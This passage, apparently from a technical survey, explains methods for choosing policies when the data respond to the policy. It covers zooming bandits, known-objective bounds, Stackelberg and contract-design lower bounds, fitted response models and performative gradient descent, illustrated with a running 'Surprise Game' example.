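Kleinberg and colleagues report that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller exponent for every environment of this kind. Their proof uses an artificial value function that is flat over long stretches and steep over very short ones, which makes the optimum hard to find. Most value functions are easier to optimize, but a grid doesn't benefit from this because its points are as closely spaced around the worst policies as around the best.

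### The zooming algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues had introduced a better method, the zooming algorithm, in *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008). The agent keeps a short list of active policies and deploys only these. Each has an average score and a confidence radius r, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n rounds of use. If we measure distance so that the value changes by at most 1 per unit, each active policy can stand in for all policies within a distance r of it. In every round the agent takes three steps:

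1. If some policy lies outside the radius of every active policy, it makes that policy active.
2. It gives each active policy an index, equal to its average score plus 2r.
3. It deploys the policy with the highest index.

One r in the index allows for sampling error, and the other allows for the possibility that a better policy lies within the radius. The agent often uses a policy that scores well, so that policy's radius shrinks and leaves gaps around it, which the agent fills with new active policies. Where scores are poor, the radii stay large, so the agent adds few active policies.

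The index keeps the agent away from bad policies. Suppose every policy's average is within its radius r of its true value, which is very likely. Some active policy covers the optimal one, and its average is at most 2r below the optimal value, so its index is at least the optimal value. The deployed policy's index is at least as high. An index exceeds the policy's true value by at most 3r, so any deployed policy falls short of the optimum by at most three times its own radius.

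The agent therefore abandons a policy with a shortfall of Δ after about 1/Δ² rounds, which add about 1/Δ to the regret. Active policies with this shortfall are at least about Δ/3 apart, so the regret depends on how many policies fit at that spacing. Kleinberg and colleagues define the zooming dimension to measure this. It is the smallest d such that, for every δ, on the order of δ^(−d) sets of diameter δ/8 can cover all the policies with a shortfall between δ and 2δ. The regret is again of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, but d is now the zooming dimension, as it is in the rest of this section. The agent doesn't need to know d beforehand. Aleksandrs Slivkins calls the algorithm near-optimal "in a very strong sense" in his textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019).

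The zooming dimension d never exceeds the number of parameters and can be much smaller. In the Surprise Game, a policy p falls short of the optimum by (p − 1/4)². The policies within δ of the optimum form an interval of width 2√δ, and covering it takes on the order of δ^(−1/2) intervals of width δ/8, so d = 1/2. Regret then grows as T^0.6 instead of T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is about 4,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. If the value falls off linearly from a single peak, d is 0 and regret grows only as √T. For a smooth peak that curves downwards in every direction, d is half the number of parameters, so with twenty parameters it is still 10.

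### What a known objective adds

An agent that knows its objective can score an untried policy π′ on data from a deployed policy π. Jagadeesan and colleagues use this score, V(π′, π), to bound V(π′), the unknown value of deploying π′. If similar policies produce similar environments, V(π′, π) is close to V(π′) when π′ is similar to π.

The bound uses the sensitivity L and the constant K from the previous section, which limits how much the score changes per unit of change in the data. If π and π′ are a distance |π′ − π| apart, their distributions are at most L·|π′ − π| apart, and hence

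|V(π′) − V(π′, π)| ≤ KL · |π′ − π|.

An agent that sees only its score has to use a weaker bound, because it can't calculate how π′ would do on the same data. If M limits how much the score changes per unit of change in the policy while the data stay fixed, the weaker bound is

|V(π′) − V(π)| ≤ (M + KL) · |π′ − π|.

The first bound doesn't contain M, so the objective can depend on the policy in any way. A lender's profit, for instance, may jump when a small change in its cutoff admits a large group of applicants with identical credit scores. The lender can calculate this jump without experimenting.

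Each deployed policy gives an upper and a lower bound on how well each untried policy would do, and the agent keeps the tightest bounds. It can discard any policy whose upper bound is below another policy's lower bound, even if it has tried neither. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider this valuable for the people affected as well, since nobody has to live under a policy that the agent discards without trying.

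### The Surprise Game with and without known payoffs

Suppose an agent deploys p = 0.25 for long enough to learn that it scores 0.5625, and wonders about p = 0.1. Against a fixed monster, the score changes by at most M = 0.5 per unit of p. K and L are both 1, so V has a slope of at most 1.5, and the scores of the two policies differ by at most 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.225. From the score alone, the agent can infer only that V(0.1) is between 0.3375 and 0.7875, so p = 0.1 might still be much better than the current policy.

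Now suppose the agent knows the payoffs and sees whether the monster is ready. It finds q = 0.25, so p = 0.1 would earn 0.5 + 0.1(0.5 − 0.25) = 0.525 if q stayed the same. If q changes by no more than p does, q under p = 0.1 is between 0.1 and 0.4. V(0.1) is then between 0.51 and 0.54, so the agent can rule out p = 0.1 without trying it.

This interval is narrower than the one from the general formula, in which Jagadeesan and colleagues use the same K for all policies. With K = 1, the interval would run from 0.375 to 0.675, too wide to exclude anything. But the monster's readiness has little effect on the payoff of an agent that fights one time in ten, so K is only 0.1 for this policy. Part of the gain comes from the payoffs alone. Even against a monster that is never ready, a policy earns only 0.5 + 0.5p, which is below 0.5625 for every p under 0.125. The limit on how fast q moves extends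 the exclusion to every p under 0.25.

Trying a bad policy can be informative. At p = 1 the agent earns nothing and finds the monster always ready. Since q falls no faster than p, the monster's readiness under any policy p is at least p, so the agent can earn at most 0.5 + p(0.5 − p). This upper limit peaks at 0.5625, when p = 1/4. The agent deploys p = 1/4 and earns exactly 0.5625, so it has found the optimum in two deployments. An agent that saw only the two scores could not rule out any policy below p = 0.625. The search ends this quickly because the monster responds as steeply as the agent's bound allows. If it responded less steeply, the upper limits would be looser and the agent would need more deployments.

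### Eliminating policies in phases

With real data, the agent must also allow for sampling error. Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm works in phases and halves its error tolerance γ from one phase to the next. At the start of each phase, the agent picks a set of policies such that every remaining candidate lies within γ/(KL) of one of them. It deploys these policies in random order, each for a number of rounds proportional to 1/γ². After each deployment, it updates its bounds on all policies and discards candidates that can no longer be optimal. It skips a policy it had planned to deploy if no candidates remain nearby, but it may deploy a discarded policy if the data would help it judge a nearby candidate. By the end of the phase, all remaining candidates are within 8γ of the optimum.

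The zooming algorithm can't simply use the better bounds. It relies on nearby policies having similar values, and without a limit on M no distance is small enough to ensure this.

The regret of the new algorithm is of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (KL)^(d/(d+2)),

where logarithmic factors are again left out. (Jagadeesan and colleagues write L_z for K and ε for L, so the product appears in their paper as L_z·ε.) The two terms correspond to early and late phases. While γ is larger than KL, the data from one policy are accurate enough to judge all the others, and the agent pays only for sampling error. This gives the √T. Once γ is smaller than KL, the agent has to deploy many policies to map how the environment responds, which gives the second term.

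As the environment responds less to the policy, KL approaches zero and only the √T term remains. With d = 2, a million rounds and KL = 0.01, the two terms are about 1,000 and 3,200, while the zooming algorithm with M + KL = 1 would have a regret of about 32,000. The gain can be even larger, because d can be smaller when KL replaces M + KL in its definition.

These savings require the agent to know KL in advance, but Jagadeesan and colleagues concede that an environment's sensitivity is generally unknown. The agent must also estimate the scores of all policies from the same data, which takes more data when the policies are very varied. If they are varied enough, the plain zooming algorithm has the better guarantee. The regret also counts only rounds, so a week under a new policy counts the same as another week under the current one, even though switching is often the most burdensome part.

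### Results since 2022

*Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to know K or L. The agent divides the policies into cells. In each new cell it deploys the policy that looks best on the data from the larger cell that contains it. It then subdivides the cells with the best results, many at the coarse levels and few at the fine ones, so it doesn't have to decide beforehand how smooth the value function is. In simulations this did better than the 2022 algorithm, which had high regret in practice and was slow because every deployment requires new bounds for all remaining policies.

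Their guarantee covers only the final policy. When the data are noisy, that policy falls short of the optimum by about T^(−1/2) + (KL)^(d/(d+2))·T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is closely related to the zooming dimension. Policies deployed during the search may fall further short. In their survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues still present the 2022 bound as the regret an agent can achieve over the whole search from smoothness alone. The new method also still needs many deployments when policies have many parameters. Halving the range of each of ten parameters splits a cell into 1,024 smaller ones, and the agent has to deploy a policy in each.

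### Why the worst case stays exponential

An agent that knows the objective may still need this much experimentation. Suppose the objective is the state, so that u(s, π) = s. Seeing the state is then the same as seeing the score, and the agent faces the ordinary bandit problem. If the value has a limited slope, a peak of height δ needs a region about δ wide, and with d parameters such a region could be in on the order of δ^(−d) places. Because the observations are noisy, checking each place takes about 1/δ² rounds. The agent therefore needs about δ^(−(d+2)) rounds to find the peak, which matches the regret of the grid.

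In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) constructed an extreme case of a hidden optimum. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy, and a follower observes it and picks the best reply. In their version, the follower is one of several types with different payoffs, and the leader knows neither the payoffs nor how common each type is.

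In this construction, the leader has three actions, so its policies form a triangle. The triangle is divided into many small ones, with the optimum hidden in one of them. Inside that one, all follower types give the reply that earns the leader 1. Everywhere else the leader earns 0, and the three equally common types each give a different reply. These replies rotate among the types, but the leader always sees each reply a third of the time, so a failed attempt gives no hint of where the right triangle is. The leader does best by trying corners where small triangles meet, which checks at most six at a time. If each side of the large triangle is divided into 1,024 parts, there are about a million small triangles, and after 43,000 rounds the leader still has about a three in four chance of having earned nothing.

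This proves that regret grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the follower's payoffs, but the leader's policies have only two dimensions, so it doesn't show how regret grows with dimension. The number of possible locations for the hidden region also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At the same spacing, ten actions would give about 10^27 cells. Bollini and colleagues credit Peng and colleagues (2019) with proving that regret must grow exponentially with the number of leader actions in the worst case, even with only one type of follower. The two-dimensional construction also violates the second view's assumption, because the value jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the hidden triangle.

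An optimum can be just as hard to find when the value has no jumps. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*, give an example in which the leader and follower share a reward. The leader picks a direction a, and the reward is the larger of 1 − Δ and θ · a, where θ is an unknown target direction. If a is far from θ, the follower's reply secures 1 − Δ. In 20 dimensions with Δ = 0.1, fewer than one direction in ten million earns more than that. With k unknown parameters, worst-case regret is at least of order T^((k−4)/(k−2)), even though the reward is linear in the parameters and the leader sees every reply. Zhao and colleagues call this the "curse of expertise" and illustrate it with a self-driving car that learns nothing from changing lanes aggressively, because other drivers always get out of the way.

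The hard cases so far are artificial, but the same exponent appears in an ordinary economic problem. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) studies an employer who can't observe a worker's effort and pays according to which of m outcomes occurs. The payment schedule is the policy. The employer knows what each outcome is worth and sees which one occurs, so the objective is known. Ai and colleagues proved that the best achievable regret is of order T^(m/(m+1)), apart from logarithmic factors. This is the bandit rate with d = m − 1, because adding the same amount to every payment leaves the worker's incentives unchanged. The rate is T^(2/3) for two outcomes and T^(10/11) for ten.

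The upper half of this result is remarkable because the distribution map can jump. A tiny raise may lead the worker to choose a different action, so no finite sensitivity L exists. Rational behaviour supplies another kind of regularity. If f and g are two payment schedules and P(f) and P(g) the outcome probabilities they lead to, then

(P(f) − P(g)) · (f − g) ≥ 0,

which means that outcomes become more likely, on balance, when they pay more. It follows that if the sums f + P(f) and g + P(g) are close, the schedules must be close and so must the outcome probabilities. The employer can therefore lay a grid over the possible sums instead of the payments. For each grid point, it adjusts the payments until payments and observed outcome frequencies add up to that point. Smoothness is thus not the only assumption that can make a search over policies work.

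### Assumptions that avoid the exponential cost

Better feedback can reduce regret if it identifies what the leader doesn't know. When Bollini and colleagues let the leader see each follower's type after the round, regret fell to order √T for a fixed number of leader actions, because the leader could work out each type's replies separately despite the rotation. Zhao and colleagues describe games in which seeing the follower's reply reduces exponential regret to √T, and others in which the leader can copy the follower and has a regret of only log²T. In their curse of expertise, seeing the reply doesn't help in this way because it is the same almost everywhere.

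Knowing how others will respond also helps. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the leader knows the payoffs of every follower type and only has to learn how common the types are. Regret is then of order √T, even if the leader sees only the followers' actions. But in that case the constant in front of √T can be very large when there are many followers and many leader actions. A parametric model of the response has a similar effect. If the data shift linearly with the policy, Jagadeesan and colleagues obtain regret of order √T, with a factor that is only polynomial in the number of parameters.

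The problem may also have fewer dimensions than it seems. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) shows that if the worker in the contract problem has only two actions, such as working hard or not, the employer needs to search over only one number, the difference in expected pay between the two actions. Regret is then of order T^(2/3) however many outcomes there are.

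The last way to avoid searching everywhere is to assume that V is concave in the policy, so that an agent can climb to the optimum. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback*, make the weaker assumption that the value is concave in the parameters of the distribution the policy produces. A seller's revenue, for example, may be an irregular function of its prices but a concave function of the average quantities that customers buy. Their agent chooses a target distribution, searches for a policy that produces it, and then improves the target. After N data points, regret is of order N^(5/6), multiplied by the total number of parameters in the policy and the distribution. The exponent is the same as for zooming with d = 4, but it doesn't rise as parameters are added. However, the agent must know which family of distributions the data come from.

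## Third view: estimate how the environment responds, then compute the best policy

On the third view, the agent should use its experiments to estimate the distribution map. With a good estimate, it can calculate the value of every policy, including those it has never tried, and deploy the best. The second view instead treats the environment as a black box, so the agent learns little about distant policies from trying one.

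Estimating how the environment responds may take far fewer deployments than trying every policy. A policy with ten parameters has too many variants to try, but one rule with a few unknown numbers may describe how the environment responds to all of them. The agent then needs only enough deployments to estimate those numbers.

In the Surprise Game, suppose the agent knows the payoffs, sees in every round whether the monster is ready, and knows that readiness is a linear function of its policy, q = a + bp. Deploying p = 0 reveals a, and deploying p = 1 reveals a + b. The policy value is

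V(p) = 0.5 + p(0.5 − a − bp),

which peaks at p = (0.5 − a)/(2b) if b is positive and this number lies between 0 and 1. (Otherwise the agent should always fight or never fight.) If the monster is ready 10% of the time at p = 0 and 70% of the time at p = 1, then a = 0.1 and b = 0.6. The optimum is p = 1/3, worth 0.567, and the agent finds it without having deployed anything nearby. Retraining would aim for p = 2/3, the stable policy, which is worth 0.5.

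The agent should deploy two policies that are far apart, because the sampling error in the slope b is inversely proportional to the distance between them. After 100 rounds at each end of the range, the typical error in b is about 0.05. After 100 rounds each at p = 0.4 and p = 0.5, it is about 0.7, which is larger than b.

Small errors in the estimate reduce V very little, because V is flat at its peak. A policy that misses the optimum by 0.05 loses 0.6 × 0.05² = 0.0015. The error in the estimated parameters shrinks as 1/√n with n observations, so the loss shrinks as 1/n.

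### Location families and the two-stage method

Miller and colleagues applied this idea to location families, which are distribution maps where the policy shifts the data linearly and changes nothing else. If the policy is a list θ of d numbers, the state is

s = s₀ + Aθ.

Here s₀ is a draw from a base distribution that does not depend on the policy, and A is an unknown matrix that describes how the environment responds to the policy.

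Location families can arise from ordinary incentives. Suppose a bank scores applicants by θ · x, where x is their list of features, and an applicant who changes x to x′ gets a payoff equal to the new score minus |x′ − x|²/(2ε). The payoff is highest where the marginal gain in score, θ, equals the marginal penalty, (x′ − x)/ε, so the applicant chooses x′ = x + εθ. Every applicant therefore moves by the same amount, and the single number ε describes how the whole population responds.

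The method of Miller and colleagues has two stages. In the first, the agent deploys n randomly drawn policies, observes one data point under each, and estimates A by a least-squares regression of the data on the policies. It then deploys θ = 0 to collect n draws of s₀. In the second stage, the agent simulates the data under any policy θ without further experiments, by adding its estimate of Aθ to each recorded s₀. It picks the policy with the lowest average loss on the simulated data.

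If the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data have about as many dimensions as the policy, which has d parameters, this approach needs on the order of d/Δ observations to come within Δ of the optimum. General methods that use only the score and improve the policy by trial and error need about d²/Δ². For ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is a thousand observations compared with a million, ignoring constants.

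Miller and colleagues found a similar gap in the credit simulator of Perdomo and colleagues. When applicants responded weakly, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand observations, while the trial-and-error method had not fully converged after a million. When applicants responded a million times as strongly, far outside the range the theory covers, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy. Two forms of retraining improved little after about 10,000 observations. But the simulated applicants responded exactly as the two-stage method assumes, so the experiment shows how much a correct response model helps, not what happens if the model is wrong.

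The policy may also affect the spread of the data. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a forecaster announces θ, and the outcome has mean μ and standard deviation εθ. Under squared error, the stable forecast is μ for any ε. The optimal forecast is μ/(1 + ε²), because a lower announcement makes the outcome more predictable. With μ = 10 and ε = 1, the optimal forecast is 5 and has half the expected squared error of the stable one. A forecaster who knows the form of the response can estimate ε from the spread of the outcomes under one forecast and then calculate the optimum.

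### Low regret without convexity

In the two-stage method, an agent with T rounds could explore for about √T of them and then deploy the policy it has calculated. Under strong convexity, exploration adds about √T to the total regret and the remaining rounds add about 1/√T each, so total regret is of order √T.

Jagadeesan and colleagues achieved the same rate for location families without assuming convexity. Their agent keeps a set of all matrices A consistent with its data. For each policy, it calculates the lowest loss possible under any matrix in the set, then deploys the policy with the lowest figure. If the actual loss is close to that figure, the policy is nearly optimal. If the loss is higher, the new data contradict some of the matrices, and the agent removes them.

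Suppose an agent in the Surprise Game knows that q = bp, with b somewhere between 0.5 and 2. The most favourable case is b = 0.5, where p = 0.5 would earn 0.625. The agent deploys p = 0.5 and earns only 0.5, because the monster is ready half the time instead of a quarter. Apart from sampling error, the agent now knows that b = 1, so it moves to the optimum at p = 0.25.

The algorithm adapts LinUCB, a standard bandit method for scores that are linear in the choice. Here the scores need not be linear, because the agent estimates the linear shift in the states and calculates the scores from its known objective. If the states have m dimensions, regret is of order √T times the larger of d and √(dm). The method assumes that the agent knows the base distribution, for instance from records made before any deployment. Regret does not count computing time, and the policy with the lowest estimated loss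 can be hard to compute when the loss is irregular.

### Fitting a response model that may be wrong

So far the agent has known the form of the response. Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, asked what happens if it assumes the wrong form. In their general procedure, the agent chooses a family of candidate maps D_β, indexed by a parameter β, and then takes three steps:

1. It deploys a varied set of policies and records the data under each.
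2. It fits β to these data, which gives an estimate β̂.
3. It calculates the policy that would be best if D_β̂ were the true map.

The result can fall short of the optimum for two reasons. Let β* be the estimate that the agent would reach with unlimited data. The misspecification error is the largest difference, over all policies, between the true policy value and the value under D_β*. It comes from the choice of family, so more data do not reduce it. The estimation error is the largest difference between the values under D_β* and D_β̂, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Lin and Zrnic proved that

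shortfall ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + estimation error).

To see why, let e be the sum of the two errors. The agent's calculated value for any policy is then within e of the true value, so the agent may overrate the policy it chooses by up to e and underrate the optimal policy by up to e. Because the agent chose the policy with the higher calculated value, that policy's true value is at most 2e below the optimal policy's.

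Under standard regularity conditions, the estimation error is of order √(k/n), apart from logarithmic factors, where k is the number of parameters in the response model, and it doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the policy. Ignoring constants, if the policy has ten parameters and the response model has one, about 100 observations reduce the estimation error to 0.1, while the grid search of the second view needs about a trillion rounds to reduce its average loss to the same level. The grid search has no misspecification error, so it eventually does better than a wrong model. But if the wrong model leaves a permanent shortfall of 0.05 in this example, that takes about 4 × 10^15 rounds.

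A wrong model can still give a nearly optimal policy. Lin and Zrnic consider a forecaster who announces a probability θ and is scored by squared error, when the true probability is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ². The forecaster ignores the squared term and fits 0.5 + βθ to data from forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data the estimate is β = μ + 0.75η, so the fitted slope partly accounts for the omitted term. The forecaster then announces (1 − β)/(2 − 4β). If μ and η are both 0.1, this forecast is 0.6346, while the optimal forecast is 0.6340.

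Misspecification error can also come from people who do not behave as the model assumes. If 5% of a population acts arbitrarily and the rest follow the fitted model, the error is at most 0.1 for losses between −1 and 1. Once the agent has enough data, its shortfall is then at most 0.2 and may be far smaller.

Lin and Zrnic tested the procedure in simulations with ten repetitions each. In one, policies had 5 or 10 parameters, and the data shifted linearly with the policy and, in some cases, also with its square. The agent fitted only a linear shift. The procedure's loss fell quickly in every case. The shortfall approached zero when there was no squared term, but otherwise levelled off at an amount that reflected how misspecified the linear model was. Retraining quickly settled on a suboptimal policy, while the trial-and-error method improved slowly.

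In another simulation, 5,000 artificial individuals each adjusted five features to raise their scores. The agent assumed that the cost of an adjustment grows with the square of its size. It approached the optimum when this was true, but converged to a suboptimal policy when the true exponent was 2.5 or 3. Lin and Zrnic saw similar patterns with a sample of 1,500 people from a credit dataset, where 11 of the 17 features could change, although the advantage in accuracy over retraining was smaller.

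The people in the credit dataset were real, but their responses were simulated, and the wrong models were all closely related to the true ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how the data change across a range of deployed models. So the evidence supports using mildly wrong models, but little is known about how wrong an actual bank's or platform's model would be. Lin and Zrnic warn that a coarse model may misrepresent some demographic groups. They suggest more flexible families, such as neural networks, for agents that know little about the response. Such families reduce the misspecification error but need more data.

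### Estimating the costs that people face

An agent can assume less about the response if it knows which choice people are making. In *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2025) studied models where people choose from a finite set of actions and the policy affects the data only through these choices. They call these models reverse causal.

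Their main example is a labour market model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury. An employer hires everyone whose test score exceeds a threshold θ. Each worker decides whether to acquire a skill, which raises the expected score but has a cost that varies from worker to worker. The benefit of the skill is the wage times the increase in the probability of being hired:

I(θ) = wage × [P(score > θ if skilled) − P(score > θ if unskilled)].

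A worker acquires the skill if the cost is at most I(θ). The share of skilled workers is therefore F(I(θ)), where F(c) is the fraction of workers whose cost is at most c. The employer knows the wage and can estimate the two score distributions from past records, so F is the only unknown part of the distribution map.

Each threshold the employer tries reveals one point on F. Suppose the wage is 1, a skilled worker scores above θ with probability 1 − θ², and an unskilled one with probability (1 − θ)². Then I(θ) = 2θ(1 − θ), which is 0.32 at both θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8. If 40% of workers acquire the skill at θ = 0.2, the employer can infer that 40% would also acquire it at θ = 0.8. A method that relies on similar policies having similar effects would not support this inference, because the thresholds are far apart.

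The employer doesn't need to observe who is skilled. In this example, skilled workers score 2/3 on average and unskilled workers score 1/3, so an overall average of 0.45 means that 35% are skilled.

Bracale and colleagues estimate F by monotone regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls, without assuming a particular formula for it. The method tolerates some errors about benefits. An employer who believes the wage is twice its true level will also estimate costs at twice their true level, but the two errors cancel when it predicts how many workers will acquire the skill. More generally, the benefit function can be wrong as long as the share of people who take an action increases with the advantage that function gives it over the alternatives.

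However, the method requires that the policy leave the data unchanged for people who take the same action. If a higher threshold also led unskilled workers to practise for the test, their scores would rise and the employer's inferences would be wrong.

### Alternating between exploring and exploiting

To keep regret low, Bracale and colleagues divide time into episodes, each twice as long as the one before. The agent starts each episode by deploying varied policies to improve its estimate of F. For the rest of the episode, it deploys the policy that is best under the new estimate. They analyse this method for two actions.

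The length of the exploration phase depends on how fast the estimate improves. Suppose that after n exploratory deployments the error in the map is about n^(−η). In an episode of N deployments with N^α of them exploratory, exploration adds about N^α to the regret and the remaining deployments add about N · N^(−αη). The two are equal at α = 1/(1 + η), so total regret over T deployments is of order T^(1/(1+η)), apart from logarithmic factors. Monotone regression has η = 1/3, which gives T^(3/4). In an episode of 10,000 deployments, the agent would explore in about 1,000, ignoring constants.

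This rate is worse than the √T rate for location families, because the agent has to estimate a whole curve instead of a fixed number of parameters. But the exponent doesn't depend on how many parameters the policy has, since the policy affects people's choices only through the difference in benefit between the two actions. The zooming algorithm of the second view has the same exponent when the zooming dimension is 2, and a higher exponent when the dimension is greater than 2.

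The agent also needs fewer deployments if it explores more where the data are noisiest. In the labour example, the best plan is to try mostly thresholds where about half the workers acquire the skill, rather than ones where almost everyone or almost no one does. The agent doesn't know these thresholds beforehand, so it adjusts the plan after each episode.

### A straight line through a curved response

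In the Surprise Game, a wrong response model affects which policy the agent chooses. Suppose the agent deploys p = 0 and finds the monster never ready, then deploys p = 1 and finds it always ready. The agent fits the line q = p through these two points and chooses p = 0.25. But the observations are equally consistent with a monster whose readiness is q = p², which hardly reacts to occasional fighting, or q = ∛p, which reacts strongly to it.

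| True readiness | Value of the chosen policy, p = 0.25 | Value of the stable policy | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.563 | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| p² | 0.609 | 0.5 | 0.636 |
| ∛p | 0.468 | 0.5 | 0.507 |

If the true readiness is p², the optimal policy is p = 0.408. The agent fights too rarely, but it still obtains most of the available gain over the stable policy. The bound from Lin and Zrnic is very loose here. The line's estimate of the policy value is off by up to 0.148, at p = 2/3, so the bound allows a shortfall of 0.296, while the actual shortfall is 0.027. The shortfall depends mostly on the error near the chosen policy and the optimal one, where the line is more accurate.

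If the true readiness is ∛p, the agent would do better with the stable policy, p = 1/8, or by never fighting, than with p = 0.25. At p = 0.25, it expects the monster to be ready 25% of the time, but the true figure is 63%. Any policy that includes fighting is worth less than 0.5 if the monster is ready more than half the time. So with this wrong model, the agent does worse than it would with the stable policy exactly when the model underestimates readiness at the chosen policy by more than 25 percentage points. Overestimating readiness can make the agent miss gains, but it can't push the value below 0.5.

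The margin differs in other environments, where the stable policy may be better or worse. The error bound guarantees that a fitted model beats a stable policy if the stable policy's shortfall is more than twice the total error. When the shortfall is smaller, the comparison depends on where the model is wrong. Using a wrong model is riskiest when the stable policy is already nearly optimal, as in the ∛p case, where it falls short by only 0.007.

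The agent can detect this kind of mistake by deploying its choice and observing how often the monster is ready at p = 0.25. Alternatively, it could assume only that readiness never falls as p rises, as in monotone regression. That assumption fits all three monsters, but after the first two deployments, readiness at p = 0.25 could still be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent would need more experiments before choosing.

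Another remedy is to keep the line but fit it only near the current policy. Suppose the true readiness is ∛p, and the agent measures the response's slope at p = 0.25 by deploying policies slightly above and below it. Using a line with this slope, the agent moves to p = 0.048. Repeating the measurement there leads it to 0.051, close to the optimum of 0.053. The line only has to be accurate near the current policy, but measuring a slope from policies that are close together takes many observations.

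## Fourth view: improve the policy in small steps

The fourth view is that an agent should always search locally, as it does when it fits a line only near its current policy. The agent estimates how small changes to its current policy would affect the policy value V, takes a small step in the direction that increases V, and repeats.

The case for local search is strongest when policies have thousands of parameters. A global search would then take too many experiments, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The agent may also lack a response model it trusts for every policy. A local search needs only the slope of V at the current policy, which is one number per parameter. However, it may stop at a local optimum, a policy that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall.

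### The two parts of the slope

Since V(π) = V(π, π), a change of policy has two effects, and the slope of V is their sum:

slope of V = direct term + response term.

The direct term is the change in score while the environment stays fixed. The response term is the change in the current policy's score as the environment reacts. In the Surprise Game, these terms are 0.5 − p and −p, which cancel at the optimum. Retraining by gradient steps follows only the direct term.

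That can fail badly even in a simple market. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, consider a seller who sets prices when average demand falls linearly with price. Suppose demand is 10 − θ at price θ, so revenue is θ(10 − θ). The direct term is 10 − θ, the rate at which revenue would rise with price if demand stayed fixed. A seller who follows only this term ends up at a price of 10, where nobody buys and revenue is zero. The response term is −θ, and the two terms sum to zero at a price of 5, where revenue reaches its maximum of 25.

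### Performative gradient descent

Izzo and colleagues proposed performative gradient descent, which estimates both terms from ordinary deployments. If the agent knows its objective, it can easily estimate the direct term by averaging the slope of the score over its current data. The response term depends on how the data would change under other policies, so the agent has to compare deployments to estimate it.

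To make this practical, they assume that the agent knows which family of distributions the data come from, but not how the family's parameters f depend on the policy. The data might follow a normal distribution with a known spread, for instance, and a mean that shifts with the policy. The response term is then a product of two factors:

response term = (change in expected score per unit of f) × (change in f per unit of policy).

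The agent can calculate the first factor from its current data and the known family. It estimates the second from its last H deployments, by fitting the linear map that best predicts the change in its estimate of f from the change in policy, with both changes measured relative to the current deployment. H must be at least d, the number of policy parameters. The agent takes its first H steps using only the direct term, to collect the deployments it needs for the fit.

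In the Surprise Game, f is the monster's readiness. Suppose the agent starts at p = 0.4 and moves by a quarter of the estimated slope each time. The direct term is 0.1, so the agent moves to 0.425. Readiness also rises from 0.4 to 0.425, so the agent infers that readiness changes one for one with p. The response term is therefore −0.425, and the whole slope is −0.35. The agent reverses direction, moving to about 0.338 and then 0.294, and halves its distance from 1/4 with every step. If it had started at p = 1/2, the direct term would have been zero, so the agent would have stayed there and had no second policy to compare. It would have had to vary its policy on purpose to learn how readiness responds.

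The size of the steps matters because they double as experiments. If each estimate of f is off by up to δ and two successive policies are h apart, the estimated response is off by up to

2δ/h + Mh/2,

where M bounds the curvature of f. Small steps let noise swamp the difference, while large ones miss the curvature. With δ = 0.01 and M = 1, the best spacing is 0.2, and the error can still reach 0.2.

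This limits how close the agent can get, because steps shrink as the slope flattens near the optimum. For a policy with one parameter and normally distributed data, Izzo and colleagues proved that the agent reaches a slope of order δ^(1/5) after about δ^(−4/5) deployments. Halving the guaranteed slope requires a δ 32 times smaller, which takes about 1,000 times as many observations per deployment.

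In their simulations, the method did better than this bound might suggest. Compared with retraining by gradient steps, it reduced the loss by about 9% in a spam-filtering problem where spammers adapt, and by a factor of more than ten in a regression problem where the stable and optimal policies are far apart. But the simulated data came from the families that the method assumes. The theory also assumes that the expected loss is convex once the environment's reaction is included, so that a point with zero slope is the global optimum. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extended the method to populations that take time to adapt.

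### Policies that cover many situations

An agent that acts repeatedly needs a policy for every situation it might face, and a predictor may respond to what it would do in any of them, including situations that never arise. *UDT1.01* describes this with a policy-selection environment. Over n steps, the agent receives an observation, acts, receives another, and so on. A situation is the history of observations so far. The environment is a function of the type

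history → (policy → distribution of the next observation).

Given where the agent is and its whole policy, the function returns the probability of each possible next observation.

A general environment of this type is too large for any agent to learn from experiments. With two observations, two actions and ten steps, there are 1,023 histories at which the agent may have to act. Even if it never randomises, it has 2^1023 policies, about 10^308. The environment can assign a different probability to each combination of policy and history, so describing it takes more than 10^310 numbers. The number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, because it is exponential in the number of histories, which is itself exponential in the number of steps.

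*UDT1.01* therefore considers locally affine environments, in which the probability of the next observation at each history is a weighted sum of the policy's action probabilities plus a constant. Changing what the agent does at one history then has the same effect on that probability whatever the policy does elsewhere. In the example, each of the 1,023 histories needs 1,023 weights and one constant, or about a million numbers in total. This total still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but no longer doubly exponentially.

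Local affineness suits local search because any smooth environment is approximately affine near a given policy, just as a smooth curve is close to its tangent. Further from that policy, the approximation can be inaccurate and may give "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. A strong locally affine environment gives valid probabilities for every policy.

### Influence measures

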